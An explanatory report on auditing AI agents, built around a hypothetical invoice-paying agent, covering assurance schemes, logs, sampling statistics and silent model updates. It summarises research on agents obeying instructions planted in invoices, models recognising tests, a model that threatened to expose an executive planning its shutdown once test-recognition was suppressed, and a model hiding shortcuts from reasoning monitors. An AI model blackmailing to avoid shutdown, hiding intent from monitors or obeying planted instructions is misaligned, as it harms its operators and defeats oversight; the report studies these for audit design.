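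Non-repudiation establishes who approved a payment, which is valuable in a dispute, but it doesn't show that the payment was right. An employee may sign in good faith after reading a summary that the agent wrote from a forged invoice, so the auditor still needs evidence about the invoice.

The concept paper is an early draft for discussion. NIST's cybersecurity centre typically uses such papers to plan demonstration projects with technology companies and then publishes voluntary guides for companies. An AIUC-1 auditor can already ask for the logs and permissions, but a NIST guide could eventually give auditors more detailed benchmarks for judging whether the logs are good enough.

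### The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, has its own assurance programme, STAR for AI. It extends a public registry where cloud companies have long posted information about their security. At the first level, a company publishes its answers to a standard questionnaire about its AI controls, which accountants would call a management assertion that nobody has examined. The second level adds independent certification and builds on ISO/IEC 42001.

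The underlying list of controls distinguishes companies by their place in the supply chain, such as those that build models, those that build applications on them, and customers. This suits agents well, because an invoice vendor with its own list can't assume that the model provider has handled a control.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* show how detailed the requirements are. One control, A&A-03, calls for independent audits based on risk, and after significant changes or when new risks emerge. To check this control, the auditor inspects the application vendor's plans for integrating AI components and confirms that the audit plan covers AI features and outside suppliers. The auditor then evaluates whether higher-risk components got suitable audits, and verifies the results and the tests behind them. At the invoice vendor, an auditor might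 find that the payment component was last audited two years ago, before it contained an agent. That finding would be useful, but the auditor would have reached it without testing any payments.

The alliance's agent-specific scheme is still a draft. Vendors can use it to prepare, but buyers should not treat a vendor's claim to follow it as certification.

### Levels for audits of the largest AI developers

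The AI Assurance Levels measure how thoroughly an outside auditor has examined a company that develops the most advanced AI. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed them in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Brundage leads a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. The levels differ in how much non-public information the auditor sees, how long the audit lasts and how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

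At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They get some access that the public lacks but still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The best outside evaluations of AI models already achieve roughly this level. At level 2, auditors get deeper access and more time, look at the company's practices as well as its systems, and check more of its statements for themselves. At level 3, they take much less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification, designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors and to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

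Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 a suitable starting point for advanced AI in general, and level 2 a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet, because auditors would need new technical methods and more experience.

A company can do badly in an audit with a high assurance level. A level 2 audit could uncover serious problems that a level 1 audit would have missed. The levels also differ from accountants' reasonable and limited assurance, so an accountant and an AI auditor may mean different things by a "high level of assurance".

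A company that only uses agents doesn't need treaty-grade verification, and it couldn't give an auditor access to its model provider's research. But it can use the same three measures when it orders an audit. For the invoice agent, a basic audit might last two weeks and rely on logs that the finance department selected. In a better one, the auditor would draw a sample from the whole year's payments, get records directly from the bank, and ask suppliers whether they received the money. The company could agree to all of that without the vendor's permission.

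An audit standard should also address who might deceive the auditor. The agent's vendor is usually unlikely to, but an employee who can edit the supplier register might use the agent to pay their own company. Bank records alone would not expose this, because they would show a payment to the registered account. The auditor would have to check who owns the supplier and whether it delivered anything, as financial auditors sometimes do when looking for fraud.

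## What evidence shows how an agent behaves?

An auditor can gather five kinds of evidence on the invoice agent: its permissions, its configuration and code, the log of its actions, tests of its behaviour, and the records that banks, suppliers and warehouses keep. Permissions limit what the agent could do, while a bank statement records what it did. An auditor can't tell from either one why the agent did it or what it would do with an invoice it has never seen.

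### Permissions and credentials

Suppose the bank rejects any payment of 10,000 dollars or more that arrives with the agent's credential, the key or password that identifies it. Such a payment then fails even if a fraudster's invoice tricks the agent into attempting it. The auditor can rely on that limit without understanding the language model, so permissions are among the easiest strong evidence to obtain.

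A list of permissions can still understate what an agent can do. An engineer may have left a second credential in a settings file, where the agent can read it and use it to reach the bank under another name. Permissions that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both register suppliers and pay them can pay anyone by first registering them as a supplier.

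The auditor should therefore read the permissions from the bank's system rather than the company's spreadsheet, get the change history for the whole period, and try a forbidden action with the agent's credential. Asking which limits are missing also helps, because Knight Capital's reviewers mostly confirmed the controls already on their list.

### Configuration and code

The configuration includes the agent's instructions, tools, settings and model version. Ordinary software surrounds the model, such as a rule that holds large payments. An auditor can read such a rule and work out what it will do, but an instruction to the model, such as "never pay an invoice twice", doesn't prove that the model will follow it.

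Even an ordinary setting may not work as it appears to. Microsoft lets companies label emails as confidential and set a policy to stop its AI assistant, Copilot, from processing them. In January 2026 customers reported that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The error did not seem to affect other folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

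An auditor who inspected the policy during those weeks would have found it correctly configured, and testing it on an email in the inbox would probably have shown it working. For the invoice agent, an auditor would therefore test a payment rule on invoices that arrive by email, through the supplier website and as scanned paper, since the software may handle each differently. The auditor also has to confirm that the live servers are running the approved files, for example by comparing hashes.

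### Action logs

AIUC wants a log to include documents, tool calls and approvals. A useful entry for a payment also records the time, the agent's version and the credential the agent used. The auditor can then pick any payment over 10,000 dollars and check whether the person who approved it had the authority to do so.

A chain of hashes exposes later edits to a log, but not entries the software never wrote. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records include who used it, when and where, and references to the files it accessed. In July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the expected record. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this could happen by accident, that a user could cause it deliberately, and that someone else had found the problem a year earlier.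 Microsoft fixed the problem in August but told Pistachio that it had no plans to disclose it to customers.

Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap slightly differently, as a record that lacked the file's name. Either way, a company that searched its log to see who had read a sensitive file could have missed someone. A chain of hashes would not have revealed the gap, because it only detects changes made to the log after it is written.

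To test whether a log is complete, the auditor has to start from a separate record. For the invoice agent, the auditor picks payments from the bank statement and looks for each one in the log, because a sample drawn from the log can't include payments that the log omits. The auditor can also check log entries against the bank statement to find payments that the agent recorded but that never went out.

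### Outcomes and source records

The auditor can compare the bank's record of each payment with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier register as it stood on the day of payment.

Comparing payments with delivery records is less reliable if the agent can change those records. If the agent can mark an order as delivered, a match between the payment and the delivery may show only that the agent wrote both. A warehouse employee's signature or a carrier's receipt would be much better evidence. Complaints are a poor substitute for the comparison because a supplier who was not paid will call, but one who was paid twice may not.

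### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen payments and all of them are correct. How many errors could the agent still be making?

Let p be the share of payments the agent gets wrong. The chance that one random payment is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

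(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 5 percent for 60 clean payments, and the exact formula gives slightly less.

| Clean trials, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence | Wrong payments in 20,000 |
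| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 975 |
| 300 | 1% | About 200 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 12 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

The 975 errors a month in the first row is an upper limit, and the agent may make none. If it made more than 975, a sample of 60 would be clean less than one time in 20. A single error in the sample raises the limit to about 7.7 percent, or roughly 1,500 payments. To show that the agent makes fewer than one error in 20,000, the auditor would need about 60,000 clean trials, which is three months of the company's invoices.

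### When the rule of three fails

The rule assumes the trials are independent. Testers might reach 5,000 by running 1,000 invoices five times each, but an agent that reads an invoice correctly once will probably do so again. The repeats therefore add less information than new invoices would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ measures how alike their results are. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.78 for repeated runs of an agent that used Anthropic's Sonnet model. With that value, the 5,000 trials count as about 1,200 independent ones, and the limit rises from 12 wrong payments a month to about 49. An invoice agent would have its own ρ, which testers can estimate from their repeated runs.

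The trials must also be representative. If 40 of the month's 20,000 invoices come from suppliers that have just changed bank accounts, a random sample of 60 will usually include none of them. The auditor should check all 40 separately, because fraud is most likely there.

Both assumptions fail against an attacker who adapts. A fraudster looks for a trick that works and reuses it, rather than choosing invoices at random. Even if 5,000 test attacks all fail, the auditor can't use that result to estimate how often future fraud will succeed. The quarterly attack tests under AIUC-1 have the same limit, though they are good for finding weaknesses to repair.

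Even if every attack had only a 0.06 percent chance of success, a fraudster who automatically sent 5,000 doctored invoices would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one paid.

How well an agent resists hidden instructions depends heavily on its model. The security startup Gray Swan tested models with 15 attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The probability of compromise ranged from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for an Nvidia model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A buyer could sensibly use those figures to rule out a model, but the 2.3 percent covers only those 15 attacks, and a new one could succeed much more often.

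### When to check every payment

An auditor can check many of the company's criteria without sampling. Software can compare all 20,000 payments with the orders, deliveries and registered bank accounts, and search for duplicates. This removes sampling error, which is substantial when errors are rare. If only one of the month's payments were wrong, an auditor who checked a random half of them would have a 50 percent chance of missing it.

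A full check is better when software can apply the criterion, the records are complete and one error could be expensive. Sampling is better when a person must judge each item, for example to decide whether the goods that arrived were what the company ordered. At ten minutes each, 20,000 invoices would take more than 3,300 hours. The two methods work well together. Software checks every payment, a person investigates the mismatches, and the auditor examines a random sample of the payments that passed, in case the software is faulty.

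Checking every payment an agent made in March shows how many were wrong that month, but those payments are only a sample for predicting April. Even if all 20,000 were correct, the rule of three gives a plausible error rate as high as 0.015 percent. At that rate, three of the next 20,000 payments could be wrong in April, even if the agent and its invoices stay the same.

### Different results from identical tests

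Only behavioural tests can show how an agent would handle a situation before it arises. Testing is difficult partly because an agent may handle the same invoice correctly one day and wrongly the next.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Running each task once would not have shown which successes were dependable and which were lucky. The share of tasks with varying results also differed between campaigns. It was 25 percent across all 87 tasks but 46 percent in a separate campaign on 50 of the same tasks.

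In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. They also change details that should not matter, such as a date format or the order of fields in a database, and measure how much worse the agent does. An auditor could easily do the same with invoices. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

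Some newer agents behave much more consistently. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. This is one model on a fairly small set of tasks, where it averaged 91 percent, so the result doesn't show that variation has disappeared. It does suggest that auditors should measure variation for each agent instead of assuming it is high. An agent can also be consistent without being accurate. In a variant of the experiment with a faster way of operating the computer, the agent never earned full credit on five tasks. Auditors can find repeated failures like these more easily than intermittent ones.

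It takes many runs to tell whether one version of an agent is slightly better than another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of coding agents on a set of 500 tasks. Detecting a gain of two percentage points took about nine runs of the set, and detecting a gain of one point took about 36, or 18,000 attempts. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. If an invoice vendor reports a one-point improvement from a single run, that is therefore very weak evidence that its agent has improved.

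### Models that recognise a test

A test is also poor evidence if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 percent. Among the models from each of the three big American developers, the newest scored highest.

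An agent can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. In July 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether recognition affects behaviour, described in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive planned to shut it down and was hiding an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but internal patterns corresponding to "fake" and "fictional" were active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened the executive.

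However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. This is reassuring about awareness that a model expresses in words, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates its internal activity into text. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs of test recognition more than 5 percent of the time, but in most of them the model almost never mentioned it, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*.

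These experiments mostly use dramatic scenarios, and nobody has shown that an invoice agent matches invoices more carefully when it suspects a test. Li and colleagues note that the bias could also go the other way, because a model may behave badly in a simulation if it infers that nothing there has consequences. Testers can make tests hard to distinguish from real work by planting instructions in copies of real invoices from real suppliers, and by avoiding round amounts and vendors called "Test Company". They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its logged behaviour on similar invoices in live use.

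An evaluator should sometimes decline to reach a conclusion, which accountants would call a disclaimer. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### The agent's written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, so an auditor who reads it may not learn why the agent paid a suspicious invoice.

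*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

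This was a small run that did not feed into any product, so 36.4 percent is not an estimate for a model that companies use. Google avoids training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already warned that penalising "bad thoughts" can make a model hide its intent. But a company that buys an invoice agent usually can't check how the provider trained the model. The model in this run also left about one shortcut in nine out of its reasoning at the start, before the pressure took effect.

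Models have been bad at controlling their written reasoning, which is one reason to trust it more. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that researchers at OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to alter their reasoning in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words, and that the models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. Later models may be better at it. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads Google's report as showing that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. That drop in performance offers the invoice company little protection, because matching an invoice to an order is an easy task.

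An auditor can still use the agent's written reasoning as a lead. If the agent wrote that it would skip the delivery check because the record was slow to load, it is worth investigating whether it did the same for any other payments that day. If it wrote "invoice matches order, paying", the auditor should compare the invoice with the order.

### TAIP, a method for combining the evidence

Auditors still have to draw a conclusion from permissions, logs and test scores, and *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a way to calculate one. Managers state a claim about the system. The auditor breaks the claim into objectives, lists the risks to each, and links each risk to tests that software can repeat. Starting from the tests' success rates, the method calculates a weighted average at each level and compares it with a preset threshold, ending with a single score for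 the claim.

Lupo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fictional Australian firm with 2,000 staff, which uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. The firm claims that both protect data and resist manipulation. The last column of the table is the product of the weights at the different levels.

| Test | Success rate | Weight in the final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files carry sensitivity labels | 78% | 21% |
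| Policy stops Copilot from using sensitive files | 85% | 21% |
| Log records Copilot's interactions | 95% | 12% |
| Controls on unapproved AI apps | 90% | 6% |
| Agent resists planted instructions | 70% | 20% |
| Live protection against abusive prompts | 80% | 12% |
| Secure login | 90% | 8% |

The first four tests concern data protection and average 85 percent, above the threshold of 80. The other three concern manipulation and average 77 percent, which fails. The final score is 81.8 percent, above the board's threshold of 80, so the result is "Green with Exceptions" and the firm has to fix the failure.

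The method's advantages are that managers must decide what counts as good enough before they see the results, and anyone can trace the final colour back to a particular test. The report also shows that the agent obeyed planted instructions in three of ten attempts, but a busy director who sees green may not read further.

Averaging is the wrong way to treat such a risk, because good logging doesn't make an agent harder to trick. If the four data tests had gone perfectly, the firm's score would have stayed above 80 percent even if eight of the ten attacks had succeeded. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can dilute local failures, and rely on the exceptions to prevent it. Yet when they graded other audit frameworks, they did not let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. To avoid this dilution, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score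 and treat it as a hard constraint.

The score is also less precise than it looks. With one more successful attack, it would have been 79.8 percent, below the board's threshold. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the test can't show whether the firm meets the threshold. The colour also depends on the chosen bands. In a separate example in the same paper, green starts at 90 percent, so 81.8 would be amber.

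TAIP also accepts evidence without checking it, and Lupo and colleagues say that someone else must verify the underlying controls. Two of the seven tests cover Copilot's policy on sensitive files and its audit log, both of which have failed for Microsoft's customers. If the firm's software had checked only that the policy was switched on, it would have reported success while Copilot was reading confidential emails.

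The firm and its scores are invented, so the case shows how the calculation works but not whether a green result predicts good behaviour. An accountant could still organise the evidence the same way but conclude instead that the firm's claim holds except for resistance to planted instructions. For an agent that can send money, that exception might be serious enough to make the whole conclusion adverse.

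## How long does an audit result stay valid?

Suppose an auditor concludes that the invoice agent paid every supplier correctly from January to March. Later events cannot make that conclusion false, but a bank that reads the report in May wants to know whether the agent still pays suppliers correctly. By then, the vendor may have switched to a new model, or the finance director may have raised the payment limit. Readers of a SOC 2 report on a past period and buyers who rely on AIUC-1's quarterly attack tests also have to assume that nothing important has changed since the audit or test.

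A material change is one large enough to require new testing or approval. Regulators of trading algorithms and medical devices have had to decide which changes qualify.

### Material changes to trading algorithms

Under Article 11 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a person chosen by senior management must review any proposed material change to a firm's live trading systems before the firm makes it. Bigger changes require deeper reviews. The firm must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance department and the risk managers about any change in what its systems do, even if the change isn't material.

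The article does not define "material". In ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the regulator defines it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to:

- how the algorithm sets prices, timing and quantities, or places its orders;
- the securities or exchanges it trades;
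- risk controls, such as thresholds and the kill switch;
- outside suppliers, data feeds and access arrangements;
- machine-learning components, including retraining.

The briefing is not binding, and "may alter" could cover almost any edit, so firms still have to use judgement. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, the invoice vendor might let its agent accept invoices up to 1 percent above the purchase order, then raise this limit eight times, by half a percentage point each time. No single increase seems worth a review, but the agent can now overpay by 5 percent. To catch this, the reviewer should compare each new version with the last tested version rather than the previous one.

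Article 11 works less well when a supplier changes something without notice, because nobody at the firm has proposed a change to review. ESMA expects a firm's contract with its supplier to give the firm access to testing documents and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent, but that power is only useful once someone has noticed the change.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is burdensome when software improves through frequent updates. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get future changes approved as part of an application for the device.

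FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the FDA's 2025 edition keeps:

- a description of each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the change, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the tests address the risks.

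The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes in the plan, each of which the manufacturer can test. If an updated device passes the tests, the manufacturer may release it without a new application. If it fails, or if the manufacturer wants to make a significant change outside the plan, a new application will probably be needed. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it. The FDA also wants manufacturers to tell users that a device has such a plan and to describe the changes that affect its use.

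*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, on data from patients who were not in the training data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Fixed targets limit how far small losses can accumulate. If each version only had to come within one point of the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points. The subgroup comparison can reveal a decline that doesn't show in the overall average.

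According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 had a plan. The guidance was still a draft for most of that year, so some manufacturers may have been waiting for the final version.

A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) assesses a proposal to bring these plans into EU device law. It considers the plans a partial solution, because they don't accommodate software that keeps learning, or agents that query databases whose contents change. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

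No regulator approves such plans for invoice agents, but the company and its vendor could agree on one. For example, the vendor could adopt a newer model after giving the company two weeks' notice, provided the model processes 5,000 old invoices without an error and obeys no more planted instructions than the old model did. An auditor could judge whether these tests are suitable and later check that the vendor ran them, but could not give a conclusion on the new version before it exists.

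### Four changes to the invoice agent

| Change | Evidence that survives | What to test again | Who would know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor updates the model | The bank's payment limit, permissions, approval rules outside the model | Reading and matching invoices, resisting planted instructions | The model provider, and others only if told |
| The payment limit rises from 10,000 to 50,000 dollars | Checks of the log, tests on smaller invoices | The new limit at the bank, approvals above it, accuracy on larger invoices | The finance department |
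| The agent gets a tool for editing supplier records | The bank's payment limit | All permissions together, planted instructions, logging of the new tool, a sample of ordinary invoices | Whoever switches the tool on |
| Invoice volume triples | Permissions, and tests on single invoices if the mix is the same | Capacity, hourly caps, checks by staff | The finance department, which may not think of it as a change |

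Raising the payment limit barely changes the software, but a malfunctioning agent capped at 250 payments an hour could now send out almost 12.5 million dollars an hour instead of 2.5 million. The auditor also has no record of the agent paying invoices between 10,000 and 50,000 dollars on its own, because an employee had to approve each one. The best existing evidence is probably how often those employees rejected the agent's proposed payments.

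The new tool weakens evidence the auditor already had. An instruction to replace a supplier's bank details was harmless when the agent could not edit them, so the old attack tests show little about what would happen now. The supplier register is also no longer an independent record to check payments against, because the agent can now edit it.

When volume triples to 60,000 invoices a month, the software stays the same, but a stress test at twice the recent peak, like the one European trading firms run every year, would have covered only 40,000. The agent would also need to make about 375 payments per working hour. The cap of 250 would block legitimate payments, and someone would probably raise it, which would be a second change. If the extra invoices came from a business the company had just bought, they might have unfamiliar layouts, and the auditor's earlier sample would not represent them.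 A measure like the population stability index could help reveal such a shift.

### Updates that nobody announces

The company controls or can at least see three of these changes, but a model update may happen on a provider's servers without the invoice vendor knowing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and software interfaces of nine model providers. None let an outsider confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the provider's published safety evaluations. All nine used dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on a fixed one. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" across ten releases in 19 months. It listed these in its release notes, but a customer who checked only the name would have seen no change.

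Staying on a fixed version helps, but the provider may still change the safety filters, hidden instructions or routing around the model. Abraham and Bucknall could study only what providers disclose, so they don't know how often this happens. They found that providers could give better proof that a version is unchanged. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so an evaluator can check later that the version is the same.

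Some changes to a system are accidental, such as the three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests. A contract requiring notice of updates would not have helped at first, because Anthropic had not planned these changes.

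Outsiders can sometimes detect a change cheaply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared adjacent periods:

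S = (1/n) × Σ |average after − average before|

The sum covers the n tokens that appear in the replies. If three tokens averaged −0.4, −1.6 and −3.0 in one period and −1.4, −0.6 and −5.0 in the next, S would be (1 + 1 + 2) / 3, or about 1.33. The researchers reported a suspected change only if S was above 1 and far outside its normal range for that service.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. At GPT-4.1's price, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year. However, only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the figures the method needs. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed any of the changes. They therefore treat an alert as a reason to investigate further.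 For the invoice agent, this would mean rerunning the invoice tests.

Chishti and colleagues propose that companies set their own pass marks for each type of risk and block any update that fails. This works if the company can stay on the old version. If an update is made without notice, the company can only run the same tests regularly and detect the change afterwards. In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the different results.

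An auditor who wants to test the model should also read the provider's terms. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competitive use, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Testing a customer's invoice agent is unlikely to count as competitive use, but Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking more directly, so it would be wise to get written permission.

### Findings that state when they lapse

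Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, also want every audit finding to include a list of the assumptions behind it, such as the model version and safety settings, and a description of what would count as a material change. If an assumption no longer holds, the finding is automatically flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. This approach also suits an invoice agent well.

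Under one proposal, auditors would time each review according to how quickly what it covers changes. They would examine governance and security practices once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor configuration and model behaviour continuously.

A report on the invoice agent might state that its conclusions assume a named model version, a 10,000-dollar limit, a list of tools, and no more than 30,000 invoices a month. Changing the model, the limit, or the tools, or exceeding that volume, would then break an assumption. It would be better for the report to state which assumptions each conclusion depends on, so that a new model suspends the conclusion about whether the agent follows planted instructions but not the one about who can log in.

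Someone also has to be able to check whether an assumption still holds. "The provider has not changed the model" does not meet this requirement, but "the version name is the same and the agent still passes a nightly test" is a workable substitute. A silent update could still affect something the test does not cover.

Deciding what should trigger a review is harder. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should count, and they warn auditors against overreacting. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capability or a new dangerous ability, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged disclosure within a set time after a change to a component such as a filter or hidden instruction. Their numerical thresholds are illustrative, and they recognise that providers could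 tune their models to pass the reference tests. Still, the disclosure rule would help the invoice company most, because the company could then rerun its own tests.

### Cost, false alarms and the auditor's role

Full audits are too expensive to repeat after every update. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that each audit of an advanced AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their most basic level and $1 million or more at the next. Auditing one invoice agent should cost far less, but a vendor that updates its model every two months would still need six audits a year if each update required one. For routine updates, it is more realistic to run automated tests and have a person investigate the failures.

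Frequent tests produce false alarms. Suppose the company tests the agent every night on 200 old invoices, drawn at random from a large collection with known answers. The agent normally gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, then an unannounced update raises its error rate to one in 100.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year before the update | Chance of an alarm on the first night after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
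| At least one error | About 66 | 87% |
| At least two errors | About 6 | 60% |

With the stricter rule, the chance of an alarm within two nights is still about 84 percent. The extra day might mean ten wrong payments, which is probably worth accepting to avoid 60 false alarms a year. If a company automatically suspended its audit findings after every alarm, readers would soon learn to ignore the suspensions, just as nobody acted on Knight Capital's 97 emails about its router.

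Continuous monitoring can also draw the auditor into running the company. If the auditor's software flags suspicious payments and the finance department stops them, the department will start to rely on those warnings and may do fewer checks of its own. At the end of the year, the auditor would have to judge controls that included its own work.

The company can reduce this risk by running the monitoring itself and deciding when to stop the agent. The auditor would receive a copy of the results, occasionally submit a faulty invoice to test whether the monitoring flags it, and tell readers when a finding is no longer valid. A small company may have nobody who can run the monitoring, and would then have to pay another firm or accept an auditor who checks some of their own work.

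## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

The company that uses the invoice agent would normally choose and pay its own auditor. The same is true of New York employers, online platforms in the EU and vendors that buy SOC 2 reports. An auditor who reports too many problems can lose the client to one who reports fewer. A randomised trial at polluting factories in India provides the best evidence on how much this matters and what might help.

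### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The auditor measures air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

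Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

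The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, averaging 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
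- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers rechecked a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors put 73 percent of their readings just below the limit, while only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Writing down a compliant figure apparently cost less than taking a measurement. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

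The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

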